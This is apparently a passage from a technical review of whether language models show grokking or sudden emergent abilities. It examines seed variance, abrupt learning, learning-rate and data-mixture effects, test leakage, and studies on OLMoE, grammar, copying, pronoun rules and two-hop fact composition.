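Graphs of ability against model size usually show one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers 200 times at each size, using a different random seed each time. The seed sets the initial weights and the order of the data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40 digits. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with runs that could add the longer numbers in one and runs that couldn't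 in the other.

As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Suppose the chance of success at four sizes is 10, 40, 70 and 95 per cent. If someone trains one model of each size, the most likely outcome is two failures followed by two successes, and they may conclude that the ability begins at the third size. Zhao and colleagues could make the same task look either emergent or smooth by choosing different seeds from their collection.

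The clusters remained when the group scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which is a continuous measure, so exact-match scoring did not create them. The addition task also had a real minimum model size. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers or two attention heads per layer, though most runs didn't succeed until the models were larger.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the group instead took Qwen2.5, an open model with half a billion parameters, and randomised its last attention layer and its output layer. They then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, and did this 80 times. With 5 per cent MMLU questions in the mix, most runs scored close to zero because they couldn't produce an answer in the required format. With 10 per cent, one cluster of runs stayed near zero and another scored at least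 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. When MMLU questions made up more than 20 per cent of the mix, all 80 runs were in the upper cluster. The runs shared most of their pretrained weights, so fully independent runs might differ more.

In another experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, so "The dog that can bark will run" becomes "Will the dog that can bark run?" A model that moves the first auxiliary instead produces "Can the dog that bark will run?" The question examples in training were consistent with both rules. When a tenth of the other training sentences had a structure that favours the correct rule, some of the 80 models, each trained with a different random seed, scored zero on test sentences where the two rules give different answers, while others scored 80 to 100 per cent. Models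 that fit the training examples well could therefore have learned different rules.

These results concern finished models, but seeds also matter for curves over training time. Averaging twenty runs can hide jumps, because the average climbs smoothly if each run jumps at a different step and hardly moves if only one run jumps. Researchers who repeat a run therefore need to plot each seed separately.

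### Plateaus that the training examples share

In abrupt learning, the network is stuck on its training examples as well as on new ones. Gopalani and Hu examined a transformer during such a plateau, while it was learning to add neighbouring numbers. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80 per cent of its output tokens were the same as the next one. Its internal representations of different positions had also become almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. They call this representation collapse.

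The network had already learned the easiest part of the task, copying the first number. Similar partial solutions appeared in other tasks. In multi-digit addition, the network first learned the leading digit of the sum, which can only be 0 or 1. In a task with running totals, where the correct output never contains the same number twice in a row, the network avoided immediate repeats but kept using the same few numbers.

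The plateau ends through improvements in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer selects the earlier tokens it uses. To add two neighbours, the network has to attend to exactly those two. The share of attention on the right positions rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8, and much of the rise came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely moving. Once enough attention was on the right positions, the loss fell quickly.

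Gopalani and Hu confirmed this by intervening in training. When they multiplied the attention on the right positions by ten from the start, the network learned faster and its representations collapsed less. When they multiplied it by 0.2 or 0.5, the plateau lasted much longer. They also copied the attention weights and embeddings (the initial representations of the tokens) from a trained network into a new one, froze them and trained the rest. This removed the plateau almost completely, but doing the same with the layers that process each token after attention, or with the embeddings alone, did not. They don't explain why attention is so slow to learn.

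This isn't grokking, because performance on the training examples plateaus too. The learning rate was constant and there was no weight decay, so the jump can't be explained by a schedule change or by weight decay slowly shrinking the weights. The model made hidden progress while the loss stayed flat, much like the modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied. Hidden progress is therefore not enough to identify grokking, and researchers also need the score on the training examples during the plateau.

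The same symptoms appear early in the pretraining of real language models. In several Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity between representations started at 0.4 to 0.65 and climbed above 0.9 within a few steps. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, and 0.43 at the next one, step 600. This suggests that large models go through a similar phase at the very beginning of pretraining, but we can infer little from it about late jumps.

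### Learning rate and data in large runs

Late jumps in large models often come from routine changes that developers make near the end of pretraining. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment. Smaller adjustments let the weights settle near good values instead of overshooting them. Many developers also switch to better data at the same time, and *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes this combination as a key characteristic of one common schedule.

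When developers change the data mix and the learning rate together, the loss curve alone cannot show how much each change contributed to a drop. *MiniLingua* (2025), a report on a small model for European languages, describes a sharp drop in loss during the last 10 per cent of training. It attributes the drop to the higher share of good data, but the developers were also lowering the learning rate to zero.

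*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo 2 models, did separate the two. The developers took a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and continued training from that checkpoint several times. Each continuation used 50 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero, and only the data differed. The table gives four of the results. OLMES is a group of multiple-choice benchmarks, and the last column is accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems.

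| Continuation | OLMES | MMLU | GSM8K sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Unchanged data mixture | 74.0 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Better web and reference text | 75.2 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
| Better web text plus mathematics | 75.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |

With the data mixture unchanged, the OLMES score rose by 4.4 points. The continuation added just over 1 per cent to the length of training, so this gain would look almost vertical on a graph of the full run. The mathematics score fell by 1.5 points, which amounts to only three problems. Adding mathematics data raised it to 52. The continued training with a falling learning rate therefore produced most of the late gain on multiple-choice questions, while the added data produced practically all of the gain in mathematics.

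A further experiment shows that part of the loss during a run is a temporary effect of the learning rate. The team trained four versions of the model with peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.0012. Late in the run, the versions with higher rates had higher losses, but all four ended with practically the same training loss after the team lowered the rate to zero. A drop in loss as the learning rate falls may therefore reveal learning that has already happened.

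The final data mixture had larger effects. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 24.1 to 67.5 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 3.3 to 43.8 per cent in the 1-billion one. The new data included GSM8K's own training problems, thousands of copies of them with different numbers, and billions of tokens of similar problems. The smaller model had solved hardly any problems after 4 trillion tokens, so its curve would look like a clear case of late generalisation to a reader who didn't know about the new data. In one trial, training on 576 million tokens, about a third of them mathematics, was enough to raise the 7-billion model from 28.5 to 63.5 per cent on the sample.

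The form of the data mattered as well as the subject. Problems with solutions written as code left the score at 25 per cent, while a version rewritten in ordinary prose raised it to 65.5 per cent. The prose version was about twice as long, but a difference this large suggests the model benefited from seeing solutions in the form it had to produce.

The jump also appears outside mathematics. *How2Everything* (2026) tested how well OLMo 2 checkpoints write instructions for practical procedures. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 8.84 to 10.43 over the last 186,000 steps of pretraining, then reached 22.29 after a stage with new data and a falling learning rate. Both changes happened in the same stage, so the comparison doesn't show which one caused the jump.

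Testing one data source against another can separate these effects with little compute. *Olmo 3* (2025), the successor to OLMo 2, compares two copies of a model, one trained further on 5 billion tokens of web text and the other on a mixture that included new reasoning data. The first scored 18.4 per cent on GSM8K and the second 26.8 per cent. The report also credits another mathematics collection with a gain of 38.2 points, but it measures that gain from the checkpoint before the extra training, so the figure also includes any effect of the falling learning rate.

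### Leaked questions, changed formats and missing checkpoints

If test questions get into the training data, they are no longer held out. A model that memorises them will show a late rise in test accuracy that comes from memorisation rather than from generalisation, as in grokking. The risk is greatest near the end of training, when memorisation is strongest according to earlier work cited in the *Olmo 3* report.

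The Olmo 3 team measured the effect by running the same late training stage of 100 billion tokens twice, once with the leaked material and once without. Removing it substantially lowered the scores on some tests, including DROP and SQuAD, which ask questions about a passage. Memorisation may not explain all of the lower scores, since the team had also removed more than 60,000 of DROP's ordinary training examples, which could have taught the model the task legitimately.

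Leakage doesn't always help. The team found all of GSM8K in its training data, but the model did better on GSM8K after they removed it. They repeat another project's explanation that the leaked problems were in a different format from the test. Finding test questions in the training data is therefore a reason to compare scores with and without them, but it doesn't prove that they inflated the score.

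Formatting can also change a score without changing what the model can do. In one Olmo 3 experiment, the training data contained the special markers that chat models use to separate speakers' turns. The model began to produce these markers in its answers, and its GSM8K score dropped from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer extract the answers. With ordinary text in place of the markers, the model scored 46.02. Fixing this problem halfway through a training run would make the math score jump.

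Extra tuning before a test can also make a performance curve jump. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Snell and others (2024) in which fine-tuning on a task made the ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. If researchers test early checkpoints as they are and the last one after tuning, part of the difference comes from the tuning. To avoid this, they need to treat every checkpoint the same way before testing it.

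Widely spaced checkpoints make gradual changes look sudden. Du and colleagues saved one about every 43 billion tokens, which was often enough to show their thresholds. But that interval is almost as long as the whole final training stage of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, and about 75 times the 576 million tokens that raised the mathematics score by 35 points. A steep line between two checkpoints shows only that the change happened somewhere between them.

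### Separating the causes

| Cause | What it looks like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing score | Accuracy leaps while errors per step fall steadily | Rescore the same answers with a continuous measure |
| Too few test questions | Scores of exactly zero, then a rise | Add questions |
| Luck of the seed | Other runs jump elsewhere or never | Repeat the run and plot every seed |
| Abrupt learning | Training and held-out scores are flat together | Score the training examples too |
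| Learning-rate decay | Scores rise as the rate falls | Hold the rate constant, or lower it on unchanged data |
| New data mixture | Gains in the skills the new data cover | Keep the schedule and restore the old mixture |
| Leaked questions | Gains on tests found in the training data | Repeat the training on cleaned data |
| New format or extra tuning | A score changes with the prompt or the tuning | Treat every checkpoint in the same way |
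| Widely spaced checkpoints | A steep line between two points | Save and test more checkpoints |

A single curve is not enough to identify the cause of a jump, because several of these factors can operate at once. When the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 went from 3.3 to 43.8 per cent, the learning rate, the data and the amount of training had all changed. The score also counted only correct final answers, so it may have missed some gradual progress earlier. Developers can learn much more by running several continuations from one checkpoint, because the earlier training is identical and they can change one thing at a time.

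A late rise counts as grokking only if the training score was already high before the rise began. The rise should also appear when performance is measured with a continuous score, and it should occur while the learning rate and the set of examples stay the same. If it appears only when the learning rate falls, the model may have learned the skill earlier without showing it in its scores.

Removing the regulariser, usually weight decay, is the most specific test of the efficiency explanation, which predicts that the rise will come much later or not at all without it. Gopalani and Hu's runs show that abrupt learning doesn't require weight decay. But the test is easy to misread in pretraining, where weight decay can have delayed benefits of its own. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) describes a model with 162 million parameters that trained for 16,000 updates,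 with weight decay only during the first 7,000. Its loss was 0.024 higher than that of a model without weight decay at update 8,000, but 0.037 lower at update 14,400. This late advantage is an effect of the regulariser, but it doesn't show that the model had memorised anything first.

Some of these checks are practical even for large models. The OLMo 2 team ran 19 small data trials using 130 billion tokens in total, about 3 per cent of the number used to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter model. Repeating training with different random seeds is harder. Several continuations from one checkpoint can show how much luck matters after that point, but only a second full pretraining run can show whether the model would reach that point again.

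## Do language models grok during pretraining?

Several groups have reported grokking, or something close to it, in the pretraining of language models, but none of their studies meets all four criteria. They usually fall short on the criterion of fit, because it is hard to show that a model had memorised anything before it generalised if it read most of its text only once.

### The sceptical case

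Jeffares and van der Schaar call grokking an "edge case" of deep learning, a surprising effect that hardly appears in practice, and they don't consider it a practical concern for developers of frontier models. They argue that researchers have mostly seen it on small algorithmic datasets, such as the division table, and that it weakens as the dataset grows. On other types of data, researchers had to induce it by starting training with greatly inflated weights. Grokking also looks dramatic partly because researchers plot accuracy, while the loss curves are less remarkable.

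The point about dataset size agrees with the experiments on small networks, where the delay disappeared once the data were plentiful relative to the model. The failure to find grokking in realistic settings is weaker evidence, because developers mostly watch the average loss over a whole corpus, which a delay in one rare skill would barely change. Researchers have to look at one skill or one group of texts at a time to find grokking in pretraining.

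### Local delays in a 7-billion-parameter model

Li and colleagues did this with OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They took ten checkpoints, one about every 120,000 steps, and studied mathematics, code, commonsense questions and chemistry. For each domain, they drew 10,000 samples from the pretraining text and reported using 10,000 test samples from a benchmark. The test samples for code must include repeated questions, since the benchmark they used, HumanEval+, has only 164 problems.

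They count a text as memorised from the first checkpoint at which its loss is below a threshold ε, if the loss then stays below ε and within 0.05 of its final value. They set ε separately for each domain so that 20 to 25 per cent of the texts qualify before training ends. They count a benchmark question as learned from the checkpoint after which the model answers it correctly with at most one mistake.

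They then grouped the texts by the step at which the model "memorised" them, and the questions by the step at which it learned them. A matching algorithm paired each group of texts with a group of questions to maximise the total similarity in meaning.

Li and colleagues found that different texts reached a stable, low loss at different times, and that benchmark scores tended to start rising steadily some time afterwards. They call this local grokking. In four matched pairs of groups from mathematics, accuracy jumped after the loss on the texts had levelled off, and the delay was longer for texts whose loss had levelled off later. They found no global grokking, in which a model would memorise most of its training text at about the same time and later improve on most questions together.

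The first problem is that a low loss doesn't show memorisation. To check how much the threshold mattered, Li and colleagues tried values of ε from 1.5 to 2 on the chemistry texts. At a loss of 2, the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 14 per cent (e⁻² ≈ 0.135). If it had memorised the text, that probability would be close to 100 per cent. They acknowledge that the model may not even have read the text by the time its loss is this low, in which case the low loss reflects "interpolation or composition of learned data", which earlier work might have counted as generalisation. The choice of ε also affects the length of the delay, because a stricter threshold makes the date of memorisation later without changing the date of learning.

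The way the questions were selected creates a second problem. If questions are grouped because the model began to answer them reliably at a certain checkpoint, the group's accuracy will jump at that checkpoint even if the model has learned nothing. Suppose a model guesses and is right half the time at each of ten checkpoints. Out of 10,000 questions, about 310 will by chance be wrong at the sixth checkpoint and right at the last four. Accuracy on this group jumps from 0 to 100 per cent between the sixth and seventh checkpoints. OLMoE was certainly learning, and its scores on whole benchmarks also rose, but the curves for the matched groups are steep partly because of how the groups were chosen.

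Li and colleagues also tuned every checkpoint before testing it, because the raw checkpoints followed instructions poorly. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, for three passes through a tuning dataset. For mathematics, that dataset consisted of mathematics problems. Muckatira and colleagues object that the delay might therefore not come from pretraining alone. Every checkpoint received the same tuning, but later checkpoints may learn more from it, so a late rise could mean that the model had become easier to tune.

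By the four criteria, OLMoE shows a rise, but the study does not establish fit. The lag is uncertain because it depends on an arbitrary threshold and on which questions were selected.

### Do the experts' pathways show a cause?

Li and colleagues looked for a cause inside the model. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. For each text, the team listed the experts with the highest average routing weights in every layer, including just enough to reach 70 per cent of the total weight. They call this list the text's pathway.

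They measured pathways in two ways. The edit distance between two texts' pathways is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Pathway consistency measures how similar a single text's mix of experts is from one layer to the next.

Early in training, nearly all texts followed the same pathway. Their pathways then diverged as the loss fell. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, the pathways of texts from the same domain became more alike again, mostly in the early layers. Pathways for mathematics and code did not steadily converge on each other. This pattern fits the idea that the model was developing shared ways to process related texts, as a general solution might require.

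The two measures also correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy. Across the four domains, the correlation was between −0.93 and −0.98 for edit distance and between 0.92 and 0.99 for consistency. For training loss, it ranged from −0.07 to 0.79.

These correlations are less impressive than they look. Li and colleagues computed them only over checkpoints after accuracy began its sustained rise. Many of the published rank correlations, such as 0.9487 and 0.9747, are exactly what four or five checkpoints with one tie would give, so each was probably computed from only that many points. Over such a short series, two quantities that both change steadily will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. The numbers from 1 to 6, for instance, have a correlation of 0.98 with their squares. Jeffares and van der Schaar illustrate the danger with a joke theory of grokking. They rounded a network's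 weights, counted how many were prime numbers, and showed that the count followed test accuracy.

The team's mathematical argument doesn't settle the question either. They prove a bound on the error of a one-layer mixture-of-experts model, and the bound is lower when the model's routing is simpler. But the proof assumes a fixed router, so it doesn't cover the change in routing during training that they want to explain.

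A replication on a smaller model is more useful because the model was tested without any tuning. The researchers trained this model, nanoMoE, with 55 million parameters, on about 25 billion tokens. Its pathways again became more alike and more consistent after the loss on the texts had levelled off, so tuning did not produce that pattern. Showing that the pathways cause generalisation would require an intervention, such as blocking the shared experts and checking whether accuracy on new questions falls more than performance on familiar texts. Nanda and colleagues did something similar when they removed the wave directions from their addition network.

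### Grammar with and without exposure

Muckatira and colleagues did no tuning and separated training examples from held-out ones. They trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on C4, a collection of web text, for 2,000 steps, or about 200 million tokens. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and tested each one on BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

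The decisive phrase for the pair about Paula is "Paula references" or "Paula reference". If either occurred in the training text, the pair belongs to the exposed group. Otherwise, it belongs to the unexposed group. The lag is the number of steps between the first checkpoint where the exposed group reaches 80 per cent and the first where the unexposed group does.

Any two groups of sentences will differ a little, so the researchers also split the sentences at random 1,000 times into groups of the same sizes. They counted a lag as significant if fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits produced one at least as long. The table gives the results for three training runs of the 60-million-parameter model, each with a different random seed.

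| Grammatical contrast | Example | Lag in each run (steps) | Significant runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, set 1 | this sketch / this sketches | 500, 200, 100 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner and noun, set 2 | a second set for the same rule | 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, set 1 | Paula references / Paula reference | 500, 300, 400 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, set 2 | the students perform / the student perform | 300, 900, not reached | 2 of 2 |
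| Irregular past forms | the mushroom went / the mushroom gone | 500, 600, 500 | 3 of 3 |
| "There" as subject | there is soon to be / there is willing to be | 500, 400, 400 | 3 of 3 |

Five of the six contrasts therefore show a significant lag in at least two runs. On the first determiner set, the average log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one rose from −1.87 at step 100 to +3.12 at step 2,000, so the improvement is not just a product of scoring by accuracy.

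The six contrasts were selected from BLiMP's 67. Muckatira and colleagues dropped 19 that the model learned too early to measure and 27 on which it never reached 80 per cent. Of the remaining 21, they kept those with a phrase short enough to search for, at least 100 exposed pairs, and an unexposed group that reached 80 per cent by step 2,000. None of these criteria requires the exposed group to improve first, so they don't guarantee a positive lag. But they limit the result to contrasts of moderate difficulty. The last criterion could also hide longer lags, because it excluded contrasts whose unexposed pairs took too long to reach 80 per cent for the lag to be measured.

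A more serious problem is that phrases found in 200 million tokens of web text tend to consist of common words, which a model learns to use sooner. The random splits preserve the sizes of the groups but not this difference in word frequency. The model might therefore do better on exposed pairs because it has learned to use "student" better than "mushroom", without having memorised any phrase.

The timing of exposure supports the same conclusion. A pair counts as exposed if its phrase appears anywhere in the 2,000 steps, so some "training" examples reached the model only after the group had passed 80 per cent. A pair also counts if only the ungrammatical version of its phrase appeared, which would do little to teach the model the right answer. A better comparison would match exposed and unexposed pairs by word frequency, and count a pair as exposed only from the step when its phrase first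 appears.

The results only partly meet the fit criterion, since 80 per cent on a two-way choice is far below the near-perfect training score of classic grokking. The training loss was also still falling quickly, from 7.59 to 4.00 over the window. The lags are short too. For irregular past forms, the unexposed group typically reached 80 per cent at step 1,000, about twice as many steps as the exposed group needed. In the division run, the network needed about a hundred times as many steps to begin generalising as to fit its training half. The window covers only the start of training, when a language model is improving at almost everything, so the study provides little evidence about late gains in a long run.

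Muckatira and colleagues found internal changes during the lag. In the first determiner set, the share of attention that one head gave to "this" when processing "sketch" rose by about 0.8. The model needs the word "this" to choose between singular and plural. The heads that changed most differed between contrasts, which suggests that the model was building parts suited to each rule. However, the group did not remove these heads to test whether grammar on unexposed pairs depended on them. They also did not show that the model had earlier relied on stored phrases for the exposed pairs.

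The exposed group generally led in the two other sizes Muckatira and colleagues trained, but the 35-million model got the unexposed pairs right earlier than the 130-million model on most contrasts. They suggest that a smaller model has to find general patterns sooner because it has less room to store examples, which would agree with the efficiency argument. But they trained the largest model at half the learning rate of the others, which could explain its slower progress just as well.

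### Copying and induction heads

The third claim is about copying from earlier in a text. If "Ms Okafor" appears in an article and "Ms" appears again later, a good model predicts "Okafor" as the next word. It can do this even if the name never occurred in training, because it only needs to find the earlier "Ms" and repeat the word that followed it.

In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens. To test copying, they gave the model 50 sequences of random tokens in a row, followed by the beginning of one of them, which it had to complete. The training loss had levelled off after 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and surged at 15 billion.

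They saw two further similarities to grokking. Models trained with half or twice the usual batch size acquired the skill after the same number of updates, about 38,000, despite training on very different amounts of text. In earlier work on grokking, the speed of generalisation had not depended on the amount of data either. The attention heads that do the copying also formed in shallow layers before deeper ones, as other researchers had seen in networks that grok.

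The flat training loss doesn't show that the model had already fit its training data, because the loss is an average over everything the model does, and copying random tokens contributes almost nothing to it. Lv and colleagues concede that the training loss doesn't capture saturation as it does in classic grokking. They offer an in-context learning score as better evidence. This score measures how much the model benefits from earlier text, and it stopped changing after about 4,000 steps, long before the surge. They infer that the model had finished learning to copy on its training text by then and learned to copy random tokens much later.

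That would be a lag, but between two different tasks. Ordinary text offers many clues besides exact repetition, such as the topic, so a model can use its context well even if it copies imprecisely. The test is stricter because the model has to reproduce an ending of at least six tokens without a mistake. If accuracy per token rose from 70 to 95 per cent, success on six independent tokens would rise from about 12 to 74 per cent, so the surge may be a steady improvement measured with an all-or-nothing score.

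Jeffares and van der Schaar mention other cases in which performance outside the training domain kept improving after ordinary validation scores levelled off, and they treat these as extensions of the original idea of grokking. The copying result also fits that description, since the model never trained on strings of random tokens.

The effect of weight decay gives little support to the efficiency explanation. If weight decay were pushing the model from a memorised solution to a general one, it should have made copying accuracy surge earlier. Lv and colleagues report that weight decay improved the final accuracy, but they describe an earlier surge only for dropout, which randomly switches off part of the attention during training and moved the surge from 15 to 10 billion tokens.

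The heads that do the copying are called induction heads. In a text of the form "A B … A", a head in an earlier layer passes information about each token to the next position, so the position of B records that A came before it. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer attends to the position with that record and raises the probability of B as the next token.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied when these heads form. They trained small models on a single pass through a billion tokens, and measured how strongly each head attended to the token it should copy. The best head improved abruptly, and the model's success at copying rose at about the same time or slightly later. The number of updates before this happened was close to

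e^13.26 ÷ (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where B is the number of passages in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each. Expressed in tokens, the predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values, for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference.

With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates. Doubling the batch size reduces the updates needed by about 23 per cent but increases the tokens needed by about 55 per cent. Neither number alone therefore determines when the first induction heads appear, whereas the surge in Lv and colleagues' test seemed to depend only on the number of updates.

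Copying must also help the model predict the text. Induction heads did not form when passages were 16 tokens or shorter, or when only 30 per cent of the passages contained a repeated pair of tokens. With more repetition, the heads became stronger but didn't appear earlier.

Induction heads first appear through abrupt learning rather than grokking, because each passage is new to the model and the plateau affects both training text and unseen text. There is also no sign that a general solution replaces a memorised one.

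The surge that Lv and colleagues saw can't simply be the formation of induction heads. Their batches contained 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, for which the formula predicts induction heads after only about 780 updates, but the surge came after almost fifty times as many. Perhaps the model couldn't copy exactly until the deeper heads formed, or perhaps its copying improved gradually and the strict test missed the earlier gains. Scoring the same answers token by token would help distinguish these explanations.

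### Rules that appear and then vanish

A model can also lose a rule that it has generalised. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on web text for 4,400 steps, or about 290 million tokens. They gave it openings such as "Sue cried because" and compared the probabilities of "she" and "he". In one run, the model chose "she" on 94 per cent of the held-out openings by step 925. By step 3,500, its score was close to zero, although the training text still came from the same mixture. Scores in the other two runs with the same settings rose and fell similarly.

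The model could still continue such sentences, but it had gone back to "he" as a default. It still scored 100 per cent on openings like "Tom cried because", where the right answer is also the more common pronoun in the corpus. The average preference for "she" over "he" crossed zero within 100 steps of the drop in accuracy in the two runs where Li and Sreedhar could measure it reliably. Both drops came before the learning rate began to fall at step 3,080, so the schedule did not cause them.

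The rule survived in all nine runs on TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories, and in none of the nine on web text. Some runs used only new text, while others repeated as few as 17 million tokens about 17 times. The amount of distinct text affected how much the rule weakened but not whether it survived. Li and Sreedhar attribute its survival to support frequency, which is how often the training text follows the rule. In TinyStories, "she" appears within 16 tokens after a girl's name or another feminine cue about 1.7 times per thousand tokens.

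The comparison between the two corpora is weak evidence for this, because they differ in many other ways. The main counting method also failed on the web text because the tokeniser split the girls' names into pieces the counter did not recognise. A simpler count of neighbouring words gave 4,547 cases for the rule and 9,908 against it. Two predictions about exactly how these counts would relate to survival were wrong.

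Editing the corpus gave clearer results. Li and Sreedhar replaced "she" with "he" after girls' names in TinyStories and left everything else unchanged. When they replaced every instance, the models lost the rule in all three runs. When they replaced 44 per cent, which left about as much evidence for the rule as against it, the rule weakened but no run lost it. They repeated the experiment with "a" and "an", changing "an" to "a" before a growing share of words that begin with a vowel. Average accuracy fell from 96 per cent to 67, 49, 29, 13 and finally 0.

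These edits turn evidence for a rule into evidence against it, rather than making the rule rare. They show that what a model learns depends on the balance of evidence, but not that a rule with few examples and no contradictions would disappear.

Restoring the rule was much harder. Li and Sreedhar added sentences to the web text in which "she" followed girls' names and "he" followed boys' names, at up to three times the frequency that sustains the rule in TinyStories, but no run recovered. They then concentrated the extra sentences in the steps before the usual collapse. One of three runs reached 100 per cent while the extra sentences lasted, then fell again after they ended.

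They interpret this to mean that a rule is easy to destroy but hard to restore. But the added sentences used only 24 names, none of which appeared in the test. The model could have learned the pronouns for those names one by one without reviving a rule for names in general. The efficiency argument leads to a similar prediction, because it depends on the number of distinct examples, and memorising 24 names takes little capacity however often they recur. An experiment with thousands of different names would test more fairly whether the rule can be restored.

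Natural ungrokking differs from the ungrokking that Varma and colleagues predicted. In their account, weight decay makes a network revert from the rule to memorised examples when the dataset is too small. Li and Sreedhar's web runs used no weight decay, and the model replaced the rule with a simpler general habit rather than with memorised examples. The study also does not establish that the original rise was grokking, because it does not show that the model first memorised particular names and pronouns while failing on others.

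The same rise and fall occurs in public models. Li and Sreedhar tested checkpoints of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and of OLMo-1B. All of them learned the pronoun rule early, and the smaller ones later lost it. The drop was largest in the smallest model and was absent at 410 million parameters. Two of the four predictions registered for these models failed, one by only 0.008, but the main pattern held.

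Large language models would therefore probably keep this rule. They might still lose rarer rules, but nobody has tested those with the same method. A skill that developers find midway through training may be gone by the end, at least in a small model.

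## Does training far past the fit teach language models to combine facts?

Small transformers can learn to combine two stored facts if training continues long after they fit their examples. This is one of the best-documented cases of grokking outside arithmetic. However, the models can rarely combine facts that never appeared in a combination during training, and experiments that train repeatedly on the same ordinary web text have shown little sign of a similar late gain.

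Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "The performer of 'Imagine' was born in". The answer depends on two facts, that John Lennon performed the song and that he was born in Liverpool. Researchers call this two-hop reasoning, and Lennon, who links the two facts, is the bridge entity. The task is easier if the model can write out its reasoning, because it can write "John Lennon" first and then use those words as input. Without written steps, it has to find both facts in its weights before it writes anything.

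The order of the layers makes this difficult. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers once, and each layer has its own weights. If the model has identified the performer as Lennon by layer 5, it can then use his birthplace only if layer 6 or a later one stores it. But the model probably learned the birthplace from sentences that contain Lennon's name, so it may have stored the fact in the early layers, which have already run. In that case, it needs a second copy of the fact in a later layer to answer.

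### Grokking on invented facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied this with invented facts, so they knew exactly what the network had seen. They created 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random facts, such as "entity 17, relation 5, entity 903". They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on all 40,000 single facts and a sample of the two-hop facts that follow from them. They kept 2,000 of the single facts out of the two-hop training facts, so the network saw them only in isolation.

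One test used new combinations of the 38,000 facts that the network had also seen in other combinations, and a second used combinations of the 2,000 isolated facts.

In the main run, the network trained on 7.2 two-hop facts for each single fact available for combining. It answered over 99 per cent of its training examples correctly after about 14,000 steps. Until then, its accuracy on new combinations of the 38,000 facts had never exceeded 9.2 per cent. That accuracy approached 100 per cent only after around 50 times as many steps as the network needed to fit the training data. On the isolated facts, the network showed no sign of generalising even after 2 million steps.

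With batches of 512 examples, one pass through this training set is about 610 steps, so the network took about 23 passes to fit its examples and more than 1,100 to generalise. The run meets the criteria of fit, lag and rise as clearly as modular division does.

It also comes close to meeting the criterion of cause. Wang and colleagues ran the network on a training question, replaced its internal state at one point with the state from a slightly different question, and counted how often the answer changed. When the network had just fitted its training data, its state in layer 5 already contained the bridge entity, but replacing that state rarely changed the answer. Later in training, the same replacement changed the answer much more often. The network answered these questions correctly throughout, so it must have changed how it got the answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that it first memorised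 most answers directly and then slowly built the second hop in layers 5 to 8.

They explain the change with the efficiency argument of Varma and colleagues. A network that memorises has to store each single fact and each two-hop fact in its training data, while one that reasons in two hops needs at most two copies of each single fact. With 7.2 two-hop facts per single fact, memorising therefore takes 8.2 stored items per single fact, against at most 2 for reasoning. By this rough count, memorising takes more storage once the ratio of two-hop to single facts exceeds 1. Consistent with the argument, stronger weight decay made the change happen sooner.

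The need for a second copy also explains the failure on isolated facts. Those facts never served as a second hop in training, so training did not lead the network to store them in its upper layers. When Wang and colleagues made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, the network learned to combine isolated facts, though much more slowly than the other facts. Models with recurrent depth extend this weight sharing by running the same layers repeatedly.

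### Comparing facts is easier

The same team also tested comparisons, such as which of two people is younger. The network again generalised long after it had fitted its training data, but this time it also succeeded with isolated facts. It can look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers and compare them in the upper ones, so it doesn't need a second copy of either age.

In a harder version, the network had to compare entities whose values it had never seen, inferring the answer from other comparisons through two further entities. It reached 99.3 per cent accuracy and had worked out most of the missing values. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models at the time, scored between 11 and 37 per cent with the facts in their prompts, while guessing would score 33. The comparison was uneven because the small network had trained at length on exactly these facts, and both larger models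 are now long out of date. The result does show that long training can make a network combine scattered information on its own.

### Does the amount of data matter, or the mixture?

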